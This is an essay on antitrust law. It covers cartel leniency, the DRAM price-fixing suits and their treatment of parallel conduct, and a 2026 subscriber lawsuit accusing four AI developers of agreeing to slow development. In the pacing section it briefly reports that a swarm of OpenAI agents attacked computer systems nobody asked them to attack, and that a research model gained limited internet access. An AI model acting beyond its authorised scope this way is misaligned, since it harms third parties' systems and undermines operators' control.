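Leniency could backfire if handling confessions leaves prosecutors less time to look for cartels whose members never confess. *Antitrust Leniency with Multiproduct Colluders* (Marx, Mezzetti and Marshall, 2015) models companies that collude in several products at once. In the model, under some rules, such a company might form a "sacrificial" cartel in a minor product and confess to it to make convictions in a more valuable product less likely, though this may be rare in practice.

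A 2022 note on JD Supra, a site for law firms' commentary, described several years of falling fines and fewer companies seeking leniency. The Justice Department was trying to revive the program with its 2022 revisions, but the new duty to report promptly could deter a company that had already waited too long.

### What leniency would do for an AI developer

Leniency would not protect a developer that regrets joining an ordinary safety pact. The Justice Department grants it only for price fixing, bid rigging and market allocation. A court would probably judge a promise to run the same safety tests under the rule of reason in a civil case, so the developer would have no criminal charge to avoid. Without a leniency agreement, ACPERA would not limit its damages either. A developer that revealed such a pact would give plaintiffs evidence and remain liable for treble damages on every member's sales.

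The rewards program wouldn't apply either, because it pays only when someone reports a crime. But any participant, employee or departing executive can hand over the records. Someone who thinks the pact is a cover for protecting the market leaders might do so without payment, as might someone the company has just fired. Developers should assume that enforcers and plaintiffs will eventually read whatever they write to each other.

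The legal position changes if the pact extends to prices or customers. Four developers that agreed on an identical surcharge for testing, or agreed not to pursue each other's largest customers, would probably have committed a crime, and each would have three rivals who could confess. If each rival independently has a 10% chance of confessing, the chance that at least one will is 27%.

The developers' employees add to the risk that someone will report the surcharge. A memory cartel could survive with only a few salespeople knowing about it, but a safety program needs researchers, security staff, lawyers and managers. If 50 people know about the surcharge and each has a 1% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one will is about 39%. Glad made a similar point about pricing software, which engineers, data scientists and product managers may all understand well enough to report.

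Some developers would qualify for leniency more easily than others. The company that first proposed the pact might struggle to show that it clearly wasn't the originator, although it could argue that it proposed only the safety tests and somebody else proposed the surcharge. A company whose lawyer attended every meeting would find it hard to claim that it discovered the problem late. Glad also rejects "Legal signed off" as a defense, since the government only has to prove that the conduct was intentional.

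A developer might also be unsure whether its conduct was criminal. It can request a marker with limited information, but it must admit wrongdoing to get leniency. If it admitted wrongdoing and the Division then decided that the pact was a civil matter, the developer would have no leniency and its customers might have a stronger case against it. It is much safer to stop the discussion as soon as someone mentions prices.

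### Could rewards help developers keep safety promises?

Cartel enforcers reward people for exposing an agreement, whereas supporters of a safety promise would want to reward them for exposing a company that breaks it. Economists have noticed that a badly designed leniency program can help a cartel survive, because members can threaten to report anyone who cheats. The same kind of threat would help hold companies to a safety promise.

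Spagnolo's *Leniency and Whistleblowers in Antitrust* discusses proposals to pay the first cartel member or manager who brings hard evidence of an undetected cartel. A similar payment could make cheating on safety less attractive to AI developers. Suppose a developer would gain $100 million by skipping a promised test, and 50 employees would know. If each has a 1% chance of reporting it, the chance of at least one report is 39%, and the penalty must exceed about $250 million to make cheating unprofitable on average. If a reward raises each person's chance to 3%, the chance of a report rises to 78%, and a penalty of about $130 million is enough.

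However, breaking a voluntary promise carries no such penalty, so there is no fine to fund a reward. The developers could write penalties into a contract, but making a company pay its rivals for releasing a product too early would look very much like cartel enforcement. A law that required the test and fined companies for skipping it would work better.

The Justice Department's October 2026 fraud program pays an award up front for tips that lead to criminal charges (Justice Department, 2026). Payment at that stage might suit safety reports, since a researcher could otherwise wait years for a fine. But the award still requires a criminal charge, and there is none for breaking a voluntary promise.

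The promise would also have to be specific enough for an outsider to check. "We tested responsibly" is almost impossible to disprove, but an employee could prove with a few documents that the company skipped a named test before release. Reports would need to go to a government agency or an independent body, because sending them to a competitor would reveal release plans. A company that quickly reported its own breach and ran the missing test should face a smaller penalty, or its managers would have a strong reason to hide the mistake.

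## Telling an agreement from parallel conduct in the later memory suits

Prosecutors could prove the first memory cartel because its members confessed. Nobody has confessed in the two major memory suits since then, so the buyers have had to argue that the makers' behavior makes sense only if they had an agreement. Both suits accuse Samsung, Micron and SK Hynix (formerly Hynix) of holding back supply, but two judges of the same federal court ruled differently. Judge Jeffrey White dismissed the first suit in 2020, and an appeals court upheld the dismissal in 2022. Judge Noël Wise allowed the second to go ahead on November 14, 2026, finding that the buyers had alleged enough for the case to continue, but not that the companies had broken the law.

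### What a complaint has to contain

An American lawsuit starts with a complaint, in which the plaintiff sets out the facts. The defendants can ask the judge to dismiss it before discovery, the stage at which each side must hand over documents and answer questions under oath. The judge assumes that the facts in the complaint are true and decides whether they would amount to a violation. This is difficult for buyers who suspect a secret deal, because any proof is in the sellers' files, which the buyers can't see unless the judge lets the case go ahead.

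The Supreme Court set the test in *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007). Customers sued regional telephone companies that had inherited local monopolies, alleging that the companies had agreed to stay out of one another's territories and to obstruct newcomers. The complaint described this behavior at length but didn't identify any conversation in which the companies had agreed to it. The closest it came was one chief executive's public remark that competing in a neighbor's territory might make a quick dollar but would not be right.

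The Court dismissed the case. Each company had its own reasons to resist newcomers, and a former monopolist might well stay in its own territory and expect its neighbors to do the same. A complaint must contain enough facts to make an agreement plausible, and facts that fit independent decisions equally well show only that an agreement is possible. The majority worried about cost, since a company facing years of discovery may pay to settle even a weak case. The dissenters thought judges could control the cost by limiting discovery.

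Rivals in a small market often move together without any agreement, which lawyers call conscious parallelism. Tom's Hardware's *Inside the history of DRAM price-fixing lawsuits* gives the example of three firms that watch one another's earnings calls and match one another's output cuts. To avoid dismissal, buyers must also allege plus factors, such as suspicious communications or actions that would have hurt each firm if it had acted alone.

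The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, is hard to satisfy. In *Musical Instruments* (2015), guitar buyers alleged that manufacturers had agreed on minimum advertised prices, and they offered six plus factors:

- The manufacturers shared a motive to conspire.
- They had acted against their own interests.
- They had adopted similar policies at about the same time.
- The FTC had investigated and obtained a settlement.
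- The companies met through a trade association.
- Guitar prices had risen while sales fell.

None of them persuaded the majority. Every company wants higher profits, so a shared motive shows very little. The manufacturers had adopted their policies over several years, and the policies looked alike because each manufacturer was under pressure from the same powerful retailer, Guitar Center.

### Why the risk of acting alone matters

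An action against self-interest is usually the most important plus factor, and it is easy to misunderstand. Cutting production can hurt a company that does it alone but benefit three companies if they all do it. In an invented example, three makers each sell 100 chips a quarter at $10. Each chip costs $4 to make, and the price rises by four cents for every chip taken off the market. Each maker can cut its output by 20 chips.

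| Makers that cut | Price | Quarterly profit of a maker that cuts | Quarterly profit of a maker that does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $10.00 | n/a | $600 |
| One | $10.80 | $544 | $680 |
| Two | $11.60 | $608 | $760 |
| All three | $12.40 | $672 | n/a |

A maker that cuts production alone loses $56 a quarter. If all three cut, each gains $72. But each maker does best by not cutting when the other two do, so none can be sure the others will follow.

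Even so, a maker can lawfully cut production first in the hope that the others will follow. Suppose it looks two years ahead. If the others follow after one quarter, it loses $56 in that quarter and gains $72 in each of the next seven, for a net gain of $448. If they don't follow, it returns to full production and loses only $56. Cutting first is profitable on average if the chance that the others will follow is above about 11%.

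Now suppose the maker can't reverse the decision because it has cancelled a plant. If the others don't follow, it loses $56 in each of the eight quarters, or $448 in total, so the gamble pays on average only if the chance that they follow is above 50%. A manager would want some assurance from the other two before taking that risk. If all three take the irreversible step, a judge has some reason to suspect that they gave one another that assurance.

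In *Musical Instruments*, the Ninth Circuit said that an action may suggest an agreement if it would be "so perilous" without one that no reasonable firm would take it. An action doesn't meet this standard merely because it was more profitable once other firms joined in.

### Why the suit over the 2016–2018 supply cuts failed

DRAM prices roughly doubled in 2016 and 2017. In 2018, consumers filed the suit lawyers call DRAM II, alleging that the three makers had deliberately slowed the growth of supply. Judge White dismissed it, finding an agreement no more plausible than parallel strategies among similar businesses in a concentrated market, according to Bloomberg Law's *Samsung, Micron, SK Hynix Win Antitrust Appeal Over DRAM Prices* (2022). A three-judge panel of the Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal on March 7, 2022. The full court declined to reconsider it that May, according to *Full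 9th Circ. Won't Review Antitrust Suit Against Chipmakers* (Simpson, 2022).

The buyers had offered eight plus factors. The most important was that each maker had passed up a chance to take customers from the others, since a company that expanded while demand was strong and its rivals held back could have gained market share. The courts didn't think this suggested a deal. According to Tom's Hardware, both found the evidence consistent with each company deciding for itself not to flood a recovering market. In the example above, a maker doesn't need a promise from its rivals to expect that if it expands, they will too, and prices will fall back to where they were.

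The buyers also relied on the companies' public statements about supply discipline. A maker that tells investors it will grow no faster than demand is also telling its competitors. But a listed company has reason to discuss production plans with shareholders, especially in an industry that has repeatedly lost money by overbuilding, and the courts treated the statements as consistent with independent decisions.

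In a 1990 case about gasoline prices, the Ninth Circuit held that even public announcements of price changes by oil companies could support an inference of agreement, because the announcements seemed to do little except inform competitors. It therefore matters whether a company meant its statement for some other audience, and investors are usually a convincing one.

The buyers' allegation that the companies attended the same industry events also failed. Companies that make the same product go to the same conferences, mostly for ordinary reasons, and attendance shows only that they had an opportunity to make a deal. The Ninth Circuit requires buyers to identify what the companies told one another, which buyers can rarely do before discovery.

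Finally, the buyers could point to a market with three large sellers, since a cartel is easier to run with so few companies. But three companies can also follow one another without talking, so they have less need for a cartel. The Ninth Circuit attributed the makers' conduct to "lawful, unchoreographed free-market behavior".

The ruling is good law, but it is rather uncomfortable because the 1998–2002 cartel would have looked much the same to an outsider who could see only prices, conferences and earnings statements. A criminal investigation brought out the evidence that exposed that cartel. The DRAM II buyers never reached discovery, so nobody knows what the companies' files from 2016 to 2018 would have shown.

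### The new suit and the companies' answer to it

*Garciaguirre v. Samsung*, filed on June 25, 2026, is a suit against the same companies. TrendForce's *New DRAM Price-Fixing Case Against Samsung, SK hynix, and Micron* (2026) identifies the plaintiffs as fourteen consumers and three small firms that assemble or distribute PCs. They want to represent a class of indirect purchasers. Such purchasers can't recover federal damages, which is presumably why the suit also relies on the laws of California, Florida, Minnesota, New York and Wisconsin. Both sides agree that the state claims succeed or fail with the federal one.

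LitNews' *Judge Refuses to Dismiss DRAM Supply Conspiracy Suit* (2026) describes the complaint and the ruling in detail. The plaintiffs say that the three makers had more than 91% of the world's DRAM revenue in the third quarter of 2025. They allege that the makers cut production from late 2022, moved capacity to HBM, and then announced between April and June 2025 that they would wind down mainstream production of DDR4, an older generation of standard memory still widely used. Prices rose sharply, and none of the three expanded conventional production by much. The plaintiffs have not proved any of this, and the companies deny having an agreement.

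Reports differ on how long the alleged price rise took. LitNews reports an increase of 697% over 18 months, while TrendForce and Tom's Hardware both report about 700% over four years. An 18-month surge would have begun about two years after the first production cuts, which fits a sudden jump in demand better than a conspiracy that started in 2022. A steady climb over four years would better support the plaintiffs' case.

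The companies have a serious explanation for their parallel conduct. AI data centers need enormous amounts of memory, HBM earns much higher margins than ordinary DRAM, and each maker had its own reason to seek Nvidia's orders. Supply can't grow quickly because an advanced DRAM plant costs $15 billion to $20 billion and takes years to bring into production. According to Tom's Hardware, the 2022 cuts came during the worst memory downturn in more than a decade, when SK Hynix and Micron were losing money. In 2026 SK Hynix reported an operating margin above 70%. That would be a very high margin for a cartel, but the shortage could produce it without one.

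In September 2026 the companies asked Judge Wise to dismiss the case. They called the complaint "essentially a repackaged version" of the conspiracy that the Ninth Circuit had rejected, as Vickers (2026) reported in *Samsung, SK Hynix, Micron say US antitrust claims over DRAM repackaged*. This was a reasonable argument to try, since in July Tom's Hardware had found an innocent explanation for every allegation and doubted that the complaint met the standard.

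Judge Wise disagreed. She first considered whether the makers had acted in parallel. SK Hynix and Micron had announced cuts three weeks apart in late 2022, but Samsung held out for another four and a half months, until April 7, 2023. The companies argued that this gap ruled out parallel action, but she found it was "not such an unreasonably long delay" as to defeat the claim at this stage. The delay is still a problem for the plaintiffs because it gave Samsung months to watch the other two, which is how conscious parallelism normally works.

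### The allegations that counted

Judge Wise agreed with the companies that the move to HBM proved nothing by itself. The plaintiffs' own complaint alleged that HBM was more profitable when the shift began, and a company needs no encouragement from its rivals to make the more profitable product.

She viewed the makers' later conduct differently. According to the plaintiffs, all three signed long-term contracts that committed their HBM supply, and Samsung and SK Hynix refused similar contracts to major buyers of conventional DRAM. A maker that shifts production to HBM can shift some of it back when conventional DRAM becomes scarce, but it gives up much of that freedom if it promises the capacity for years. A rival that kept its capacity flexible could win the customers left behind.

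I should be fair to the companies here, because both halves of this have fairly good innocent explanations.

A chip buyer like Nvidia presumably wants guaranteed supply, and a long contract protects the memory maker if AI spending collapses. A seller that expects prices to rise has good reason not to commit to prices for ordinary customers in advance.

The plaintiffs also cite Micron's closure of Crucial, its 30-year-old consumer brand, which they say removed a retail source of memory during a shortage. Micron announced the closure on December 3, 2025. Tom's Hardware points out that Micron was moving output to data center customers who paid more, which seems enough to explain the decision. The plaintiffs' best reply is that a brand is hard to rebuild, so Micron was leaving the retail market to its rivals for good when anything it sold there would have fetched record prices.

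Judge Wise considered these moves together with the makers' failure to expand. She wrote that, at the pleading stage, they looked like moves that "no reasonable firm would make without a prior agreement". Considering them together matters a lot because each one alone has an ordinary business explanation, but the plaintiffs can argue that it would be odd for all three companies to pass up the same opportunity in so many ways.

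Her reasoning about **delayed plants** is stronger. Samsung and Micron allegedly delayed or halted new DRAM plants. She compared the decision whether to build a memory plant to the refinery decisions in the 1990 gasoline case, in which the Ninth Circuit observed that "Changes in refinery capacity are not readily reversible". The decision to build is therefore like the 50% gamble from the example rather than the 11% one. The timing could still help the companies' defense. Postponing a $15 billion plant during the 2022 slump would have been prudent, but leaving it unbuilt when prices were at record highs is harder to explain.

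The companies said that they had left DDR4 on different timelines, while the plaintiffs alleged that all three made the decision within one quarter. The companies also blamed Chinese competition, but Judge Wise noted that this "is not in the complaint" and wrote that they "offer no rationale for their sudden, rapid, and coordinated exit".

That part of the ruling is mostly about procedure. A judge deciding whether to dismiss a case generally has to work from the complaint, so an explanation that depends on other facts has to wait. Chinese producers have been expanding, and if three companies faced the same low-priced competitor in the same year, they might all have quit the same product without talking to each other. The companies can bring evidence of this later, and it may be a good defense.

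### The identical customer questions

The plaintiffs' most striking allegation is that in January 2026 all three makers began asking customers near-identical questions before selling to them. The makers said the aim was to stop hoarding and resale, but the plaintiffs see the questions as a way for the three to police jointly who gets memory. Judge Wise found that the questions "strongly support a plausible inference of conspiracy".

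The companies offered booming AI demand as the obvious explanation. She rejected it because the vetting began years after the AI boom and the move to HBM. Her reason is only partly convincing, because hoarding becomes a problem when a shortage turns severe, which can happen years after demand starts to grow. January 2026 therefore isn't a suspicious date in itself.

The similarity of the questions is much harder to explain without an agreement. A memory maker has to respond to a rival's price or its customers will notice, so prices move together even when nobody has talked, but the market doesn't force a company to copy a rival's questionnaire. Three compliance departments working separately would probably cover the same subjects with different questions, order and wording.

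The three makers could have ended up with the same form innocently. A customer might have passed one maker's questions to another, or all three might have hired the same consultant or adapted the same published template. In *Musical Instruments*, pressure from one retailer explained why the manufacturers' policies looked alike. But those policies appeared over several years, while the memory makers allegedly adopted theirs within a month.

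The companies also objected that the plaintiffs had never alleged an exchange of vetting information. Judge Wise answered that requiring such direct evidence "is not the standard". She was surely right, because plus factors would have no purpose if buyers had to describe the secret conversation in their complaint.

The vetting finding is probably the most important part of the order for AI developers, who have their own reasons to check customers and may want to use the same checks as one another. Judge Wise treated the matching questions as evidence of the agreement the plaintiffs allege, which is to restrict supply. She did not decide that vetting customers is unlawful, or that using the same questions is.

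### The allegations that did not count

Some of the plaintiffs' theories failed because their own complaint contradicted them. They alleged that the makers had abandoned DDR3, an older generation of memory, but admitted that Micron had kept producing it. Judge Wise called the alleged conduct "neither parallel temporally nor parallel in kind".

DRAM II weighed against other allegations. The companies' statements to investors were too similar to those the Ninth Circuit had already found insufficient. The allegations about industry conferences went further than the earlier ones, but the judge still declined to rely on them because, in her reading, DRAM II "all but forecloses" giving weight to such meetings unless the plaintiffs identify what the companies exchanged there.

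She called the market's structure neutral. A market with three sellers and very expensive plants makes conspiracy and lawful parallel behavior easier to the same extent, so its structure can't help a judge choose between them.

The table puts the two rulings side by side.

| Issue | Suit over the 2016–2018 cuts | *Garciaguirre v. Samsung* |
|---|---|---|
| Result | Dismissed in 2020; upheld in 2022 | Dismissal denied in November 2026 |
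| Alleged restriction | Slower growth in DRAM supply | Production cuts, capacity tied to HBM, exit from DDR4, little expansion despite record prices |
| Actions against self-interest | Each maker had its own reason not to flood a recovering market | The HBM move alone made sense for each maker; the long contracts, Crucial closure, delayed plants and failure to expand did not, on the facts alleged |
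| Joint exit from a product | Not at issue | Supported an agreement for DDR4, but not for DDR3 |
| Near-identical customer questions | Not at issue | Strongly supported an agreement |
| Statements to investors | Insufficient | Insufficient |
| Industry meetings | Insufficient without details of what the companies exchanged | Not relied on, for the same reason |
| Few sellers | Consistent with lawful parallel conduct | Neutral |
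| Companies' explanation | Independent restraint | AI demand, rejected at this stage |

Tom's Hardware's *Judge denies motion to dismiss DRAM price-fixing lawsuit* reports that Judge Wise compared the chipmakers to "hawks flying in formation". But companies can act in parallel without an agreement, and the plaintiffs still have to show that the chipmakers had one.

### What happens to the case now

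The companies' answers to the complaint are due on December 7, 2026, and Judge Wise has scheduled the first case management conference for January 12, 2027. Discovery would then let the plaintiffs' lawyers look for the kind of internal messages that the DRAM II buyers never saw. Drafts of the vetting questions should show whether the three companies wrote them separately or one received them from another.

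The standard also rises at summary judgment, when the companies can ask the court to rule before trial that the evidence is too weak for a jury to consider. The Supreme Court held in *Matsushita v. Zenith* (1986) that plaintiffs who rely on circumstantial evidence must then offer something that tends to exclude the possibility that the defendants acted independently. In the SRAM case, the buyers got past this stage against Cypress with evidence of what the rivals had exchanged. The *Garciaguirre* plaintiffs will probably need similar evidence, and matching questionnaires may not be enough.

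Judge Wise's order also doesn't bind other judges, whereas DRAM II, the 2022 ruling it distinguishes, binds every federal trial judge in the Ninth Circuit. Defendants usually can't appeal immediately when a judge refuses to dismiss a case, so it may be years before the Ninth Circuit decides whether she read DRAM II correctly.

### A rule for any small group of rivals

Together, the two rulings suggest that judges should be most suspicious of moves that only make sense if rivals follow. That test is too broad on its own, because a company with few rivals always considers how they will react. For example, a company may lawfully raise its price on Monday and lower it on Friday if nobody follows. Suspicion is reasonable when the company would have suffered badly if its rivals had not followed and couldn't easily have reversed the move.

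The rule applies fairly directly to AI developers. Suppose one developer's tests show that its new model helps novices make dangerous pathogens, and it delays the release. The delay helps it avoid lawsuits and a damaged reputation whatever its rivals do, so delaying makes sense even if no other company does the same. If three others find similar problems in their own models and also delay, a judge should see parallel conduct rather than an agreement.

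Suppose four developers cancel large data centers in the same quarter, while customers are waiting for capacity, and all four cite safety. None can quickly reverse the decision, and any one that had kept building could have taken the others' customers. A judge who followed Judge Wise's reasoning would probably let an antitrust suit against them continue. Safety might be the real reason for all four, but the companies would need evidence of that.

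A common argument in AI is that no developer can slow down alone, because a less careful rival would overtake it. If a company's executives say this and the company then slows down in the same month as its rivals, their statements support the plaintiffs' main argument, that it would not have slowed down without an agreement. The company may have had good reasons to change its mind, but it will need records from the time that explain them.

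Developers that want to stay within the law should therefore decide separately and write down their reasons before they learn what the others will do. It also helps to record whether the company would go ahead if every rival did the opposite. Developers should write their own policies too. Copying a rival's published safety rule is not an agreement, but a developer that does so should note where the text came from. These steps do not help companies that have signed a joint pledge.

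European law treats parallel conduct similarly. In *Wood Pulp* (1993), the EU's Court of Justice held that parallel behavior proves coordination only if coordination is the only plausible explanation. But the European Commission can search company offices before it brings a case, so it depends less on inference than American consumers who sue. European law is also stricter than American law about meetings. When a company receives a competitor's sensitive plans and stays in the market, the authorities can presume that it took them into account unless it shows otherwise. An AI developer whose rival reveals a release date at a safety conference in Paris should object at once and record the objection.

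## The 2026 lawsuit over slowing AI development

The memory buyers had to infer an agreement from what the chipmakers did. The subscribers suing four AI developers can cite many public statements by executives, but it is much less clear that any company changed its behavior because of those statements.

### How the proposal became public

People at the leading developers had discussed a joint slowdown for months. In June 2026, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark and Marina Favaro, who leads the company's research arm, called for a mechanism that would let developers and governments slow or temporarily pause frontier development together (Quartz, 2026). By mid-July, the heads of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had each published proposals for regulating frontier AI. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) called the proposals "remarkably similar".

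On July 28, laboratory staff published a statement titled "Pacing the Frontier". According to Fortune (2026), more than 1,200 people signed it, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. The statement asked the US government to help build tools that could slow AI development if that ever became necessary. It also described "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow", a phrase that the subscribers now use against the companies.

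Amodei made a more specific proposal on September 12 in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He argued that developers had to improve their models more slowly because AI had begun to speed up its own development, and because a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. He proposed three steps:

1. Each developer gives outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's. Anthropic committed to this immediately, whatever its rivals did.
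2. Developers in democratic countries coordinate on safety standards and on limits to "the rate of unchecked AI progress". Amodei warned that some of this was legally difficult and would need government support.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

He wrote that pacing did not mean halting training. It meant taking enough time to make models safe and letting outsiders confirm it.

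Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied the same day. He agreed "that we need to pace the frontier" and said of the evaluators that "we will do the same" (Reece 2026, *Pacing the frontier*). Elon Musk, who runs SpaceXAI, also backed the call that day (Murphy 2026, *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development*). So did Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, as Huamani reported.

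Two days later, Altman said that OpenAI did not need to wait for an antitrust exemption. The next day, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks, according to Stan (2026) in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*.

### What the subscribers allege

Four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini filed *Buist v. Anthropic* on September 18 in the Northern District of California, the same court that is hearing the new memory case. They want to represent every paid subscriber in the country. They allege that Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google agreed to improve their competing products more slowly, and that this makes a subscription worth less. They ask for treble damages, an injunction and a jury trial.

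The subscribers accept that a company may slow down independently, and that companies may ask Congress, the White House or any agency for regulation or even an antitrust exemption. They object that the companies agreed among themselves before any of those bodies had acted.

Stan points out that the subscribers do not claim the safety fears are fake. Proving bad faith would do little to help their case, because good intentions are not a defense. Their complaint relies on executives' public statements and press reports, with no internal documents or confidential witnesses, and describes an agreement "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public".

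No ruling on the complaint had been reported by early December 2026. Defendants in federal court normally have 21 days to respond after formal service, or 60 if they waive it, and companies in large class actions often negotiate more time. The developers will almost certainly ask the judge to dismiss the case, and the judge will also have to follow DRAM II.

### Agreeing with a rival and agreeing to act

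*AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (ABC News, 2026) described Amodei and Altman as agreeing that development needs to slow down. They agreed in the sense of sharing an opinion, but an agreement under Section 1 requires a commitment.

Altman gave an opinion when he said the industry needs to pace the frontier. His "We will do the same" is a promise to admit evaluators, which doesn't limit how fast OpenAI improves its models. The subscribers can answer that Amodei called the evaluators the key step for verifying any pacing commitment. On their account, the companies set up the monitoring first, much as the memory makers exchanged sales figures to check on one another.

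The best precedent for the subscribers is probably *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939). The manager of a Texas cinema chain wrote to eight film distributors, naming all eight on each letter, and demanded that they make cheaper cinemas charge at least 25 cents for certain films. The distributors largely complied. The Supreme Court held that this was a conspiracy even if they had never discussed it with each other, because each knew that the plan called for joint action and took part in it. Similarly, a public essay could be an invitation to act jointly, and separate public replies could be acceptances.

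But the cinema manager's letter named a price, and the distributors changed their contracts to match. Amodei's proposal set no speed limit or release dates, so a company could not easily tell whether it was complying. As late as December 2, Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows AI policy, opened *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) with the question "What does it mean to pace the frontier?" Vague terms are not a complete defense, since rivals can agree simply to ease off, but they make it harder to argue that the replies alone created a binding understanding.

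Lehane's statement may matter more than the essay. Like the DRAM II buyers, the *Buist* plaintiffs can't say what the rivals told one another, but OpenAI has confirmed that some of them were working together. Those contacts help the plaintiffs a great deal if the companies discussed how long to hold back new models, but very little if they were designing evaluator access. Lehane named Anthropic and Google DeepMind but not SpaceXAI, so the claim against SpaceXAI seems weaker and depends mostly on Musk's public support.

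The subscribers also treat the request for a government waiver as proof that the companies knew the law was a problem, and Altman's refusal to wait as proof of intent. The first inference is weak because a company that asks for permission may be holding off until it gets an answer. Penalizing companies for asking would also discourage others from doing so. The second inference depends on what Altman intended to do without waiting. He said OpenAI could begin "the work of providing this confidence", which might mean testing models and giving evaluators access rather than slowing down.

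A shared motive is another common plus factor, and critics have suggested one. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, noted that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to go public, so a slowdown could protect its lead. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called the industry's request for an exemption a ruse. However, protecting Anthropic's lead doesn't explain why its rivals would join. They might want to spend less on the race, but they would also give up their chance to catch up.

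### Public signals and invitations to collude

Suppose a shop owner posts a notice saying that prices on the street are too low and everyone should raise them, and the owner across the road posts one saying "I agree". If both raise their prices the next morning, the notices are strong evidence of an agreement. An enforcer may still have a case against the first owner if neither raises prices, even though customers have lost nothing.

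The best-known American case about signaling through public announcements is *United States v. Airline Tariff Publishing*, which the Justice Department brought in 1992 against eight airlines and the company that distributed their fares. An airline could post a fare increase two weeks before it took effect and see whether its rivals posted the same one. If they did, the increase went ahead. If they didn't, the airline could withdraw or postpone it without losing any passengers. Airlines also used codes to link routes, so that one could offer to end its discount on a route important to a rival if the rival ended its discount on a route important to the first airline. The airlines settled and gave up most of these advance announcements, so no court decided whether they had broken the law.

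Travelers couldn't buy a fare that hadn't started, so the postings were mainly useful to other airlines. Amodei's essay had a much wider audience, including lawmakers and the public, and he asked for government action as well as cooperation from rivals. The essay is a poor example of signaling compared with the announcements in the Ninth Circuit's 1990 gasoline case, which did little except inform competitors.

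The FTC has gone further and acted against companies that invited rivals to collude, even though the rivals never accepted. In 2004 Valassis and News America, the two publishers of the coupon booklets in American newspapers, were in a price war. On a call with stock analysts, Valassis's chief executive said the company would stop trying to win back market share, described the prices it would quote, and threatened to resume the price war if News America pursued its customers. The FTC argued that the analysts had no need for so much detail. In 2006 Valassis accepted an order that barred it from making such invitations.

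U-Haul, the truck rental company, accepted a similar order in 2010. According to the FTC, its chief executive had told managers to raise their rates and tell its competitor Budget that it should do the same. Later, on an earnings call, he said U-Haul would keep its prices up for a while to see whether Budget followed.

Section 1 did not cover either company's invitation, because that section requires an agreement between at least two parties. But Section 5 of the FTC Act bans "unfair methods of competition", and one company can violate it alone. The FTC reasons that an invitation to fix prices does not benefit customers and that the rival may accept it without leaving any proof. Both companies settled, so no court tested that reasoning in their cases.

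Section 5 gives private plaintiffs no right to sue, so the *Buist* subscribers can't use it. State law sometimes allows such suits. In *Liu v. Amerco* (2012), a federal appeals court let a U-Haul customer sue under Massachusetts consumer protection law over the failed invitation, because she claimed that U-Haul had raised its own prices while waiting for Budget to follow.

The FTC could still investigate the AI developers, and the administration might be willing to, since it dismissed their exemption request as "moat-digging" (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). Amodei's essay would be hard to challenge because it ties the legally doubtful coordination to government support. A private message suggesting that every developer hold back its next model until spring would be much closer to the U-Haul case.

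The European Commission has also acted on public signals without proving an agreement. In 2016 it accepted binding commitments from 14 container shipping companies that had regularly announced price increases several weeks in advance. The announcements usually gave only the size of the increase, so customers learned little about what they would pay. If an AI developer published a planned delay, a European official could similarly ask whether the notice is useful to customers or mainly helps rivals decide whether to delay too.

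### Whether anyone slowed down

An agreement can violate Section 1 even if nobody carries it out, but subscribers need a real or threatened loss to sue over it. A change in behavior soon after September 12 would also be good evidence that the replies were commitments.

OpenAI's first pause came in July, well before the essay. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported Altman's statement that the attack by OpenAI's agents had forced the company to pause its own training. Axios also reported that on August 18 OpenAI announced a two-week pause of some reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. The third pause began on September 20, eight days after Altman's reply, and ended on October 1. OpenAI (2026) explained in *Managing frontier AI risk* that it paused because a research model had gained limited internet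 access.

The subscribers will point to those eight days, but OpenAI's September pause had its own cause, affected its most capable models and ended in less than two weeks. It also began two days after the lawsuit. OpenAI had an obvious reason not to pause while facing a claim that it had agreed to slow down, so it probably thought the problem was serious.

The pauses also weaken the argument that no developer can realistically slow down alone, but they do not defeat it. Amodei hoped that pacing might gain "even an extra year or two", and a company that can survive two weeks without training its best models might not survive a year. He also wrote that a coordinated approach would give developers time "without sacrificing commercial advantage". The subscribers can use that remark to argue that each company wanted its rivals' cooperation before making any serious sacrifice.

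Amodei described a longer delay at Anthropic, saying the company had held back its Mythos model for four months for safety reasons, as Constantin (2026) reported on October 21 in *"I take responsibility": Amodei defends Anthropic's race to the top*. The essay was published only 39 days before that report, so most of the delay must have come before the essay. If Anthropic made that choice alone, it was lawful, however much subscribers wanted the model.

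OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had also said he expected and hoped that "voluntary slowdowns" would become common. *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) quoted his statement on September 6. The remark is consistent with each company deciding independently to slow down, although a rival could also have taken it as encouragement.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 30, 2026), Amodei described Anthropic's further safety steps as voluntary and unilateral. He also wrote that everything was "happening faster" and that the industry still needed to slow down. He was writing after the lawsuit and had good legal reasons to choose those words, but they still count against the claim that the four companies had already put a slowdown into effect.

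### What a late model costs a subscriber

Federal antitrust law recognizes money lost on a subscription as an injury. The subscribers must also show that the agreement caused the loss and that the loss came from reduced competition.

Suppose ten million people each pay $20 a month for a service, and a new model would make it worth $4 a month more to each of them. An agreement that delays the model by two months would cost each subscriber $8, or $80 million in total, and trebled damages would be $240 million. But if the developer would have charged $3 a month more for the better model, each subscriber would lose only $2, and trebled damages would fall to $60 million.

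Economists can estimate the $4 with surveys that ask customers to choose between versions of a product at different prices. The two months are harder to estimate because someone has to work out when the model would have come out without the agreement. Any delay the developer would have chosen anyway doesn't count, so four months of waiting for Mythos would be excluded if Anthropic had decided on it alone.

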